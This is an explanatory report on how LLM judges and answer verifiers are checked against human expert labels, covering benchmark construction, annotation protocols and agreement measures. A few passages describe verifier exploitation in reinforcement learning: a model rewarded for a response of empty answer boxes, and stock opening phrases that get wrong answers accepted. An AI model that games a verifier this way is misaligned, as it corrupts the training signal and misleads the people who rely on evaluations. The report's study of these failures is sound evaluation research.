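# Calibrating LLM judges against human expert labels, and how verifiers respond to answer form and subject area

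## What an LLM judge does and what it means to calibrate one

An LLM judge is a large language model that decides whether another system's answer is acceptable. Developers use LLM judges because having people assess every answer is slow and expensive. They use the verdicts to train models, calculate benchmark scores and decide whether to release models. Judges make mistakes, and the usual way to find out how many and what kind is to compare their verdicts with those of human experts on the same answers.

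*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how three automatic checkers judged one response to a probability question. A pirate searches seven islands, each with a one-in-five chance of holding treasure, and the question asks for the probability that exactly four of them do. The reference answer, meaning the answer that the question's compilers treat as correct, is 448/15625. A model works through the binomial formula, adds a short Python calculation and answers 0.028672. The two numbers are exactly equal, so the response should be accepted. A simple rule-based checker and a language model both rejected it. Only math-verify, an open-source program that parses mathematical expressions before comparing them, accepted it. The language model's error is surprising because tolerance for different notation is the main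 reason to use a language model for this task.

A verifier is any system that makes this kind of decision. It receives a question $Q$, a response $R$ and a reference answer $A$, and returns a verdict $V$, which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, write this as

$$V = \mathcal{V}(H(Q,R),\,A),$$

where $H$ fixes how much of the response the verifier sees: either the final answer alone, which a program has cut out of the text, or the whole response with its reasoning. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, use nearly the same definition but let the verifier return a graded score, which a threshold then turns into a yes or a no.

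The verdict measures whether a response agrees with the reference answer, not whether it is correct. Yan and colleagues instruct their judges not to work out the correct answer themselves, so a judge that follows this instruction will reject right responses when the reference is wrong. The reference is still useful, since removing it from the prompt lowered the accuracy of one strong judge, Qwen3-32B, from 95.8% to 78.9%.

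Whether a response agrees with the reference answer can also be a matter of judgment. In another of their examples, Zoe has picked five apples, six remain on the tree, and the task is to find the difference between the two numbers. The reference answer is 1 and the response is −1. The human annotators accepted the response, but the judge rejected it because of the sign, and one could side with the judge. From here on, a human label therefore means the verdict that people reach under a written protocol, which has to settle cases like this one.

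The two papers just cited describe unrelated benchmarks with the same name. In this report, "cross-domain VerifyBench" means the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one response from QwQ-32B. "Reference-based VerifyBench" means the one by Yan and colleagues, which has 2,000 responses from 22 models, sorted by type of answer, and a harder companion set of 1,000 called VerifyBench-Hard. Human annotators labelled both. There are also two benchmarks called VerifierBench. *CompassVerifier* (2025) introduces one for matching answers, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) introduces one for judging proofs. When a later paper cites "VerifyBench" without further detail, the reader has to check the reference. *AutoVerifier* (2026) and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) both use the reference-based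 one.

### Three kinds of verifier

A rule-based verifier is a program that compares answers by parsing them and applying fixed rules. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how one such verifier, math-verify, works. The program extracts the answer that follows the model's reasoning and parses it into a standard form. It then wraps the reference answer in the LaTeX command for boxing a final result and compares the two. Without the wrapping, parsing can alter the reference expression and cause a comparison error unrelated to the response.

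Rules take little compute and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject a right answer because it is written differently from the reference. *TinyV* (2025) catalogues such answers, including the interval (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, ∞) where the reference answer has +∞ at the end. Some harder cases require algebra to recognize a match. In a physics problem from cross-domain VerifyBench, the reference answer is the line y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and the response gives x = (3/2)y + 10, which is the same line solved for the other variable.

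Unlike other verifiers, an LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to compare a response with a reference answer. The template of Yan and colleagues contains the problem, the reference answer and the response. It instructs the model to compare only the final results, ignore differences in units, symbols and form where the answers are essentially the same, and end with a line reading "Final Judgment: Yes/No". Ordinary software then reads that line. Small choices in this process matter. In some tests, Li and colleagues limited the verifier's output to eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the Qwen3 models, which reason in writing before they decide, produced no valid verdict on full responses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) uses two versions of its prompts, one with the original question and one without it. Without the question, a judge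 has no basis for treating "B" and the text of option B as the same answer.

A specialised verifier is a language model fine-tuned to give correct/incorrect verdicts. The xVerify models, which have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, output the verdict directly, while some other verifiers write out their reasoning first. *CompassVerifier* presents a family of specialised verifiers for both evaluation and training. These models are attractive partly because they can save computation. Yan and colleagues point out that a large judge that writes out an analysis of every response can use about as much computation as the model that produced the responses.

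In practice, developers mix these. One common arrangement runs the rules first and sends some or all of the rejected answers to a small language model to recheck. This would help with the plus sign above, but it can't catch wrong answers that the rules accept. *AutoVerifier*, from August 2026, runs a library of code modules in a fixed order of priority, with a prompt as the fallback.

### What the verdicts are for

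LLM judging became common after Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They compared strong language models' preferences with people's and argued that the models could substitute for human raters.

By 2026, LLM judging had spread well beyond picking the better of two chat replies. Researchers now test judges on long-form writing and mathematical proofs, which may have no short answer to match. Verifiers that compare answers with a reference have also become a standard part of training reasoning models.

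In that training, a form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, the verifier marks them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. Usually nobody looks at the individual verdicts. Wrongly rejecting an answer deprives the model of a useful signal, but wrongly accepting one is in a way worse, because the model learns to produce whatever got past the verifier. Cai and colleagues show an example in which the LLM verifier accepted a response ending in a long run of empty answer boxes, although the reference answer was −50. They also simulated verifiers with known error rates. With one that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones, the trained model averaged 14.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.8% with error-free rewards. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern with real verifiers.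 Judges that did well on their benchmark produced clear gains when they supplied the reward, while weak judges could make the trained model worse.

Benchmark scoring is simpler because the score is just the share of responses that the judge accepts. An isolated error hardly changes the score, but a judge that errs more in one direction does. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that some reported improvements may come from judging errors rather than better models.

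The third use is as evidence for a release decision, which is whether to deploy, restrict or withhold a model. Here the judge may assess safety rather than correctness, such as whether the model refused a dangerous request or stayed within its instructions. These questions often have no reference answer, only a written policy. The verdict has the same structure, but a wrong "accept" now means that an unsafe response is counted as safe in the evidence.

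### Four outcomes and three rates

Comparing a verifier's verdict with the human label gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are for 1,000 hypothetical responses, based on error rates that Lee and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Human label | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 450 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Unacceptable | 150 (false positives) | 350 (true negatives) | 500 |
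| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable responses that the verifier accepts, here 450 of 500, or 90%. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate. Specificity is the share of truly unacceptable responses that the verifier rejects, here 350 of 500, or 70%. The base rate is the share of all responses that are truly acceptable, here 50%, and it depends on the set of responses, not on the verifier.

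A judge needs both sensitivity and specificity, since either is easy to achieve alone. A judge that accepts everything has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and it gives every model a score of 100%. Less extreme versions occur in practice. *AdvancedMathBench* tested models as judges of proofs and reports a true positive rate of 96.4% and a true negative rate of 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 78.9% and 73.3% for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. If "positive" here means a valid proof, Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs and most of the invalid ones.

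How far a verifier's score is from the truth depends heavily on the base rate, the share of responses that are correct. In the table, the verifier accepts 60% of responses when 50% are correct, and a quarter of its acceptances are mistakes. VerifyBench-Hard has a lower base rate, with 291 correct responses out of 1,000. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the verifier would accept about 262 of the correct responses and about 213 of the wrong ones, for a score of roughly 47% when the true figure is 29%. Nearly half of its acceptances would be mistakes. A low base rate also makes plain accuracy hard to interpret. A verifier that rejected every response in VerifyBench-Hard would be right 70.9% of the time, slightly more than the 70.6% that Yan and colleagues measured for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a capable model.

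Cai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 38% of the responses a rule-based system marked wrong were in fact correct, and they present this as a false-negative rate. That figure is a share of the rejected responses, whereas the false-negative rate (one minus sensitivity) is a share of the correct responses. The two can differ a lot. In the table, 50 of the 400 rejected responses are correct (12.5%), and 50 of the 500 correct responses are rejected (10%). With a base rate of 90%, the same verifier would have 90 false negatives among only 160 rejections, or 56%, while its false-negative rate would still be 10%.

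Both rates are also averages over the responses used to measure them. The same paper cites tests in which LLM-based verifiers wrongly accepted between 35% and 66.8% of answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A verifier's specificity on ordinary wrong answers would not have predicted these error rates.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

In statistics and machine learning, calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy. A judge is well calibrated in this sense if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. This is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge can tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. If half the responses in a set are acceptable, a judge that gives every response a 50% chance of being acceptable is perfectly calibrated.

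People who work with LLM judges often use "calibration" instead to mean agreement with human graders. They have the judge and the humans mark the same responses, count how often the verdicts match (800 times in 1,000 in the table), perhaps correct for chance agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, and adjust the prompt until agreement is high enough. The comparison has to be with people rather than another model. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that on 50,000 answers Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct, a trained verifier agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time and a rule-based one 22.2%. That is good evidence that the trained verifier behaves more like Gemini, but it also gets credit for repeating Gemini's errors.

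The last meaning of calibration is correcting a judge's scores using its measured error rates. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses that have both a human label and the judge's verdict. They then use those two rates to convert the raw share of accepted responses into an estimate of the true share. For the judge in the table, a raw score of 60% converts back to 50%. The method treats the human label as the truth, which assumes that people either agree or have a rule for settling their disagreements.

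In the rest of this report, calibration refers to agreement and correction. Calibrating a judge means estimating its error rates against human labels, then using those rates to correct its scores or to limit the conclusions drawn from them.

Correction can make a mediocre judge's score usable because it adjusts the total, but it leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. After the 60% has been corrected to 50%, the 150 wrongly accepted responses are still among the 600, and the corrected figure does not show which they are. That may not matter for a benchmark score, but someone who needs to find the few dangerous responses in a large set gets only an estimate of how many there are. In training, Cai and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to individual rewards, which makes the rewards right on average (if the error rates are right) but also more variable.

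## How human experts produce the labels a judge is checked against

Before anyone can estimate a judge's error rates, people have to label a set of responses. They choose which responses to label, write down what counts as acceptable and settle their disagreements. These choices affect the judge's measured error rates, sometimes by a lot.

### The steps of a labelling protocol

The simplest way to choose responses is to draw them at random from the ones the judge will handle in practice. Error rates measured on such a sample apply directly to the judge's normal use. The drawback is that experts may have to label many responses to find enough unacceptable ones. If 5% of responses are unacceptable, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them, which is too few to estimate specificity precisely. Benchmark builders therefore tend to search for informative responses, often using other language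 models to find them.

The annotators also need written criteria, because matching answers requires judgment. They have to decide whether a missing unit matters and whether 0.33 is acceptable when the reference answer is 1/3. Written criteria let different annotators decide these cases in the same way, and the judge can receive the same instructions.

Two annotators label each response without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdict. An annotator who sees the verdict first may go along with it in doubtful cases, which raises the judge's measured accuracy without making the judge any better. When the two annotators disagree, a third person decides. Some papers call this person a meta-annotator.

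Suppose two annotators each mislabel 5% of responses, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 90.25% of responses, they disagree on 9.5%, and both are wrong on 0.25%. If the third person, who settles the disagreements, also errs 5% of the time, another 0.475% of all responses get a wrong label. About 0.7% of the final labels are then wrong, compared with 5% for a single annotator.

That calculation depends on the mistakes being unrelated, and often they won't be. Li and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with pairs of answers such as HOOC–COO⁻ and HC₂O₄⁻, which are two ways of writing the same ion. Two annotators who don't know this will both reject a correct answer, and because they agree, no third person will check it.

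The agreement rate, the share of responses on which the first two labels match, also counts shared mistakes as agreement. It would be 90.5% in the example above. If every response has one right label, each disagreement means that one of the two annotators was wrong, so the annotators' average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. Shared mistakes could make it much higher.

### Subject rules in cross-domain VerifyBench

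Cross-domain VerifyBench comes close to this textbook protocol. A team with backgrounds in its four subjects picked about 1,000 questions in each subject, at the level of university courses or national and international competitions. Reviewers with graduate training then removed ambiguous, trivial or redundant questions. The responses all came from the open reasoning model QwQ-32B. They averaged 4,553 tokens and often included reconsidered steps and abandoned attempts.

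Two annotators labelled each response and an independent reviewer checked the result. In a second stage, two annotators cross-checked 200 responses per subject, or about a fifth of the benchmark. When annotators met an ambiguous case, they discussed it with the team responsible for the standards until they reached a consensus, then recorded the case to help improve the guidelines. Revising guidelines partway through can leave earlier responses with labels based on an older version unless someone rechecks them.

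The general rules ask annotators to overlook superficial differences, such as "alpha" and "α", and to recognise equivalent answers in LaTeX, symbols or ordinary language. The rules for each subject go further:

- In mathematics and physics, annotators pay attention to units and notation. In physics they also check that the dimensions are consistent and that any conversion is valid.
- In chemistry, they accept both systematic and common names, treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and allow some flexibility in how a response writes a reaction equation.
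- In biology, they accept technical, everyday or Latin terms if these are biologically accurate, and put weight on whether the concept and mechanism are right.

Annotators mark a response wrong if the model derives the right result but gives a wrong final answer. A tutor might give the same work most of the marks, but the rule is reasonable for a benchmark about final answers, since a user or a scoring program would take the final answer at face value.

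Annotators read the whole response and could use its intermediate steps to interpret the final answer. In half of the test settings, however, the verifier received only the final answer, extracted by a program. If a response states its unit in the text but not in the final box, only the annotator sees the unit. Some of the verifier's apparent errors in those settings may therefore come from missing information.

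Li and colleagues report inter-annotator agreement of 0.88 to 0.92 but do not name the statistic. If these are plain agreement rates, annotators disagreed on 8–12% of responses, and the average annotator was wrong on at least 4–6%. If they are values of Cohen's kappa, they correspond to plain agreement of about 94–96% on a set where 45% of responses are correct, and the average annotator was wrong on at least 2–3%. The final labels should be more accurate than the individual annotators' labels because a reviewer checked them, but the agreement figures don't measure how much more accurate.

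The larger limitation is that QwQ-32B wrote every response. A judge's error rates on this set may not apply to other models, whose different styles or typical mistakes could make their responses easier or harder to judge.

### Preselection in reference-based VerifyBench

Yan and colleagues wanted more variety in the responses and used a language model to make the labelling manageable. They collected questions and reference answers from 41 sources, 21 on logical reasoning, 16 on mathematics and four on general reasoning. They used Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's general-purpose model, to sort the questions by answer type (number, mathematical expression, multiple choice or free text). They dropped proofs and open-ended questions and drew 2,000 questions of each type. Each of 22 models then answered all 8,000 questions, producing 176,000 responses.

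Llama-3.3-70B also gave each response a first verdict. For each question, the team randomly picked two responses the model had accepted and two it had rejected, and sent these four to human annotators. At least two people labelled each question and its responses, and a meta-annotator settled disagreements.

Four people did the main labelling: an undergraduate and three people at master's level, with between five months and a year of experience in research on language-model reasoning. Two doctoral students were the meta-annotators. The annotators were not subject experts in the usual sense, but for many items their knowledge is probably enough, since they only have to compare a response with the reference answer. Advanced mathematics is more of a concern, because recognising that two expressions are equal can take mathematical knowledge. The workload was also heavy, since four responses to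 each of 8,000 questions would make 32,000 responses, or 16,000 labels for each of the four annotators if two people labelled every one.

The annotators could see Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts while they worked, and their instructions were to check whether each one matched "the actual situation" and correct it if it didn't. They did not approve everything, because the model's later verdicts matched only 83.25% of the labels in the finished benchmark. Still, both annotators saw the same suggestion, so a wrong but plausible verdict could mislead them both. Such errors would raise the scores of Llama-3.3-70B and judges that make similar mistakes. The account of the annotation process doesn't report how often the annotators agreed, and because both saw the same suggestions, a high rate would have been weak evidence that the labels were correct.

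Choosing which responses to label by a model's verdicts also changes the model's apparent error rates, even if every human label is right. The hypothetical judge from the earlier table of four outcomes accepts 600 of 1,000 responses, including 150 wrong ones, and rejects 400, including 50 correct ones. Suppose researchers send annotators 400 of the accepted responses and all 400 rejected ones. On average, the sample contains 350 correct responses, of which the judge accepted 300, and 450 wrong ones, of which it rejected 350. Its sensitivity now appears to be 86% instead of 90%, and its specificity 78% instead of 70%. Researchers can easily correct for this if they keep a record of the sampling. In this case, they would count each accepted response one and a half times.

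After the labelling, Yan and colleagues balanced the set by keeping 250 questions per answer type, each with one correct and one wrong response. The finished benchmark therefore has 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong responses. Balancing makes plain accuracy easy to interpret, because accuracy then equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. It also removes every question for which the annotators found only correct or only wrong responses, so very easy and very hard questions are probably underrepresented.

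### Selecting the responses on which models disagree

Strong judges do well on the balanced set, so Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench-Hard from cases on which judges had disagreed. They generated about 1.45 million responses with 18 open models and had five language models judge them. They kept the responses on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these across subjects and sources, and gave them to the annotators, who this time did not see any model's verdict. Removing unsuitable items left 1,000 responses.

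Under the selection rule, either two or three of the five judges were right on each response, so their average accuracy on the set has to lie between 40% and 60%, however good they are in general. When Yan and colleagues tested the same five models on the finished benchmark, the average was 60.6%. This is slightly above the maximum, so some of the models' verdicts must have changed between the selection and the test.

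This limit doesn't apply to models outside the panel, which makes some comparisons misleading. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b are nearly tied on the standard benchmark, at 95.80% and 95.85%, but score 71.8% and 87.9% on VerifyBench-Hard. Part of that gap may be real, but the hard set was defined by disagreements among five judges, which included Qwen3-32B but not gpt-oss-120b.

VerifierBench, the answer-matching benchmark in *CompassVerifier*, takes selection by disagreement further. The team started with more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 judged them without writing out their reasoning, and math-verify also judged responses to some mathematics questions. If all the judges agreed on a response, the team discarded it as too easy. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, then judged the remaining responses several times with different prompts. Responses to which it gave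 the same verdict each time became training data. After some cleaning, about 5,000 disputed responses went to human annotators. The final test set has 2,817 responses.

VerifierBench's annotators had to explain their labels. This took more work, but it produced a catalogue of over 30 recurring patterns, each with a ruling on how to label it. The other benchmarks have no such catalogue. The description of the annotation does not give the number of annotators or their rate of agreement, so it is hard to tell how consistently they applied the rulings.

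| | Cross-domain VerifyBench | Reference-based VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responses | 3,989 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,817 |
| Models that wrote the initial pool | 1 | 22 | 18 | 53 |
| How responses reached annotators | One response per chosen question | Two accepted and two rejected by one model | Five judges split two against three | Judges disagreed in two rounds |
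| Share labelled correct | 45% | 50% | 29% | 39% |

Sending annotators only the responses on which judges disagree is an efficient way to find difficult cases, but it misses the mistakes that all the judges make. If all five judges accept a wrong response, no human annotator sees it. These shared mistakes may be the most important to know about, because adding a second or third judge doesn't catch them. To find them, annotators would have to label a random sample of the responses on which the judges agreed.

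In both benchmarks, most of the disputed responses were wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this to larger models being more likely to accept incorrect answers, and *CompassVerifier* also suggests that LLM judges may lean towards false positives. They may be right, but if most responses in the initial pool were wrong, most of the disputed ones would be wrong too, even with judges that err equally in both directions. The pool for VerifyBench-Hard included responses from weak models, and Gemma-3-1B contributed the most responses to the final set (12.3%). Settling this would require knowing the share of correct responses in the whole pool.

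### When the right label depends on the protocol

All these benchmarks treat the human label as the truth, but their rules would sometimes give the same response different labels. Suppose a physics question asks for a speed and a response gives the right number without a unit. Annotators following the rules of cross-domain VerifyBench should pay attention to the missing unit, whereas Yan and colleagues prompt their judges to ignore units. Their written instructions to human annotators do not define what counts as a match, although an hour of video training may have covered it.

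Equivalent expressions raise a similar problem. The same prompt tells judges to accept any answer that can be transformed into the reference answer. The VerifierBench rulings mostly agree, but when a question asks for a simplified expression, annotators label an answer incorrect if it is not fully simplified, even if it equals the reference. This seems right to me, since simplifying was the task, but a judge that follows the prompt would accept such answers and be marked wrong.

 

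Other VerifierBench rulings cover cases that would never appear in a short prompt. If a question asks by how much a quantity decreased, and the response and the reference answer have opposite signs, the response is correct, because one of them uses the minus sign to express the decrease. If a response reaches the right answer but then reconsiders and ends with a wrong one, it is incorrect. In one example from the benchmark, a model had to sort 17 words alphabetically, and its response was labeled incorrect because it put "octennial" before "ocean", although everything else was in order.

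VerifierBench also has a third label, "invalid", for 199 responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer, or whose question has a damaged or incomplete reference answer. Annotators can use it to flag a faulty question, which the judges in the main test cannot do because they are instructed to treat the reference answer as always correct and never question it. In its main results, *CompassVerifier* counts invalid responses as incorrect, so a good response to a question with a damaged reference answer is counted as wrong.

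The reference-based benchmarks mostly remove doubtful items. Yan and colleagues gave annotators one button to skip responses they could not judge with confidence and another to mark an item as invalid, and a single invalid mark excluded the item. VerifyBench-Hard omits half of the 2,000 disputed responses. The VerifierBench team left out numerical answers when it was unclear how much error to allow. These exclusions make the remaining labels more trustworthy, but a judge in everyday use still has to assess the kinds of responses that the benchmarks leave out.

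Some disagreements would remain even if every annotator were careful and competent. For example, the criteria might support both accepting and rejecting a response, so that 60% of qualified annotators would accept it and 40% would reject it. Two annotators chosen at random would agree 52% of the time, and the data would then contain no sign that the response is controversial. If a third annotator from the same group breaks the tie when they disagree, the final label is "acceptable" about 65% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new annotators would produce the opposite label about 46% of the time.

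When annotators disagree about a response, it makes little sense to call a judge right or wrong based on one final label. Keeping every annotator's label and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for unanimous and divided cases is more informative. The judge can then be compared with the annotators themselves. If individual annotators match the final label only 65% of the time on divided cases, a judge that does the same is performing at a human level. For safety policies, the people responsible could also decide in advance that a divided vote counts as unacceptable. More labelling would not settle that decision, because it depends on which mistakes they are willing to risk.

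### How label errors limit measurement

Where there is a right label, annotators will sometimes miss it, and this limits what a benchmark can measure. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge disagrees with all of those and scores 95%. More generally, if a judge's true accuracy is $a$, a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured accuracy is

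$$m = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon.$$

The first term covers responses where the judge and the label are both right, and the second covers those where both are wrong and therefore agree. With 5% label errors, a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 86% and a perfect judge scores 95%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to nine.

Label errors matter most near the top of a benchmark. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b differ by a single response out of 2,000 on the standard reference-based set, so one wrong label could account for the difference. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score 97%, and a judge that scored 95.85% would have a true accuracy of nearly 99%. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the leading judges can still improve or are limited by label errors.

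A perfect judge would score 95% against labels that are 95% correct. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the annotators would score 100% and rank above the perfect judge, despite being right only 95% of the time. Showing annotators a model's verdicts creates this risk because it makes the errors in the labels correlate with the judge's errors.

Label errors distort a judge's measured performance most when one kind of response is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are unacceptable, and annotators mislabel 2% of each kind. They label 19 acceptable responses as unacceptable and one unacceptable response as acceptable. Of the 68 responses now labelled unacceptable, only 49 really are. A perfect judge rejects those 49 and accepts the other 19, so its specificity appears to be 72%, although its overall accuracy still appears to be 98%. In a safety evaluation with few violations, it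 is therefore worth having more people check the responses labelled unacceptable, even when the overall error rate is low.

Rechecking the responses on which the judge and the label differ can correct label errors, but only those that count against the judge. Suppose 5% of 1,000 responses are mislabeled and a judge is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the label errors. The judge and the label differ on 140 responses, and a perfect recheck finds the 45 wrong labels among them. It misses the other five because they match the judge's verdicts, so the judge now scores 90.5% instead of its true 90%. If the judge and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the recheck misses many more wrong labels. Rechecking a random sample of the responses on which they agree gives an estimate of how many.

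## Which measures show that a judge is reliable

Once people have labelled a set of responses, the simplest way to summarise how a judge did on them is to count how often its verdicts match the labels. Suppose experts label 100 answers, and the judge then marks the same ones:

| Human label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

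The judge agrees with the experts on 91 answers, but a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with them on 90.

### Agreement, kappa, correlation and Youden's J

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which the judge's verdict matches the label, here 91%. It measures how often the judge is right on this mix of responses, so it is useful only if later responses have a similar mix.

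Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds what two unrelated raters would reach by chance. The experts accept 90% of the answers and the judge accepts 95%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 85.5% of the answers and both would reject 0.5%, so they would agree on 86%. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.91 - 0.86}{1 - 0.86} \approx 0.36,$$

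where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. Kappa treats the two raters alike, so it suits a comparison between two annotators when neither is the standard for the other.

Correlation is used most often when judges give graded scores. It measures whether the judge gives higher scores to the responses that people score higher. A judge that scores every response exactly one point too high still correlates perfectly with the human scores, so a high correlation doesn't mean the scores are right. For the yes/no verdicts in the table, the correlation is 0.38.

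Youden's J measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

The judge accepts 88 of the 90 right answers (98%) and rejects 3 of the 10 wrong ones (30%), so J is 0.28. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (64% here), which ranks judges in the same order as J.

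Of these measures, only J stays the same when the share of right answers changes and the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not:

| Share of answers that are right | Agreement | Kappa | Correlation | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The 91% is misleading because it comes almost entirely from right answers. If the wrong answers were unsafe responses, the judge would let 70% of them through. In training, it would reward the same share of wrong answers. It would also be a poor filter, raising the share of right answers only from 90% to 93%. It distorts this model's benchmark score less, giving 95% instead of 90%, but it would give a score of 84% to a weaker model that gets half its answers right.

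With only ten wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 7% to 65%. This makes J uncertain too, and adding more right answers wouldn't reduce that uncertainty much.

### Ranking models and measuring them

A judge that scores a 90% model at 95% and a 50% model at 84% still puts them in the right order. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why. If $x$ is the true share of acceptable responses and $y$ is the share that the judge accepts, then

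$$y = \text{sensitivity} \cdot x + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - x).$$

For two models that the judge treats alike, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\Delta y = J \, \Delta x.$$

The gap the judge measures is the true gap multiplied by J, here 11 points instead of 40. As long as J is positive and the judge has the same error rates for both models, their order stays the same. Detecting the smaller gap takes more responses, because random variation can more easily hide it.

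Ranking models in the right order is enough for choosing between two models or checking whether a change to a model helped, but not for a decision that depends on a threshold, such as deploying a model only if fewer than 1% of its responses break a policy. The top-ranked model can still miss the threshold, so such a decision needs either a very accurate judge or a correction for the judge's errors.

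Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy. In their example, 83 of 1,000 responses violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 other responses, while judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most responses are harmless, but judge A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. In 75.2% of these, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that was best at ranking models, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1, which ignores correctly identified negatives.

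J is not always the best guide even for ranking, because it reflects the size of the measured gap but not the noise around it. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 20% of responses are violations. One judge catches 25% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other responses, while a second catches 20% and wrongly flags none. They prefer the first judge, whose J is 0.225 rather than 0.20. But if two models had true violation rates of 20% and 25%, and each judge saw 1,000 responses from each model, the first judge would on average report a gap of 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.2, and the second a gap of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.9. The second judge would therefore detect the difference slightly more often, despite its lower J.

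A more serious problem is that a judge may be more reliable on one model's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, which is hardly distinguishable from zero. The same judge did better on mathematics questions, with values of 0.52 and 0.40. The two models' true accuracies in mathematics differed by 0.3 points, but the judge's raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

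A team should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before relying on a ranking. This matters most when the models perform similarly, because a small difference in the judge's error rates from one model to another can outweigh the real difference between the models.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

None of these measures has an obvious pass mark. A kappa of 0.6 may be poor on a simple task but better than most people manage on a subjective one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with individual human annotators, testing whether it matches the rest of the group about as well as a member does.

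The procedure needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate how well the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the annotator left out.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the annotator does ($\rho^f$), and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge ($\rho^h$). A tie counts for both.
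3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person. The judge "wins" against this annotator if the result is statistically significant.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. At 0.2, a judge can pass even if it does at least as well as the expert on only 75% of items, while the expert does at least as well as the judge on 90%. They set the largest allowance for experts because experts cost the most. This makes sense for a researcher with a limited budget, but it's harder to defend in a safety evaluation, where the harm from a mistake may far outweigh the cost of an expert's time. In their experiments,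 nearly every judge failed when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.05, and nearly every judge passed when it was above 0.3.

The test assumes that the annotators' shared view is a good stand-in for the truth. When the labels are categories, a judge gets the best possible score by always giving the majority label, even on items where the majority is wrong. Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree.

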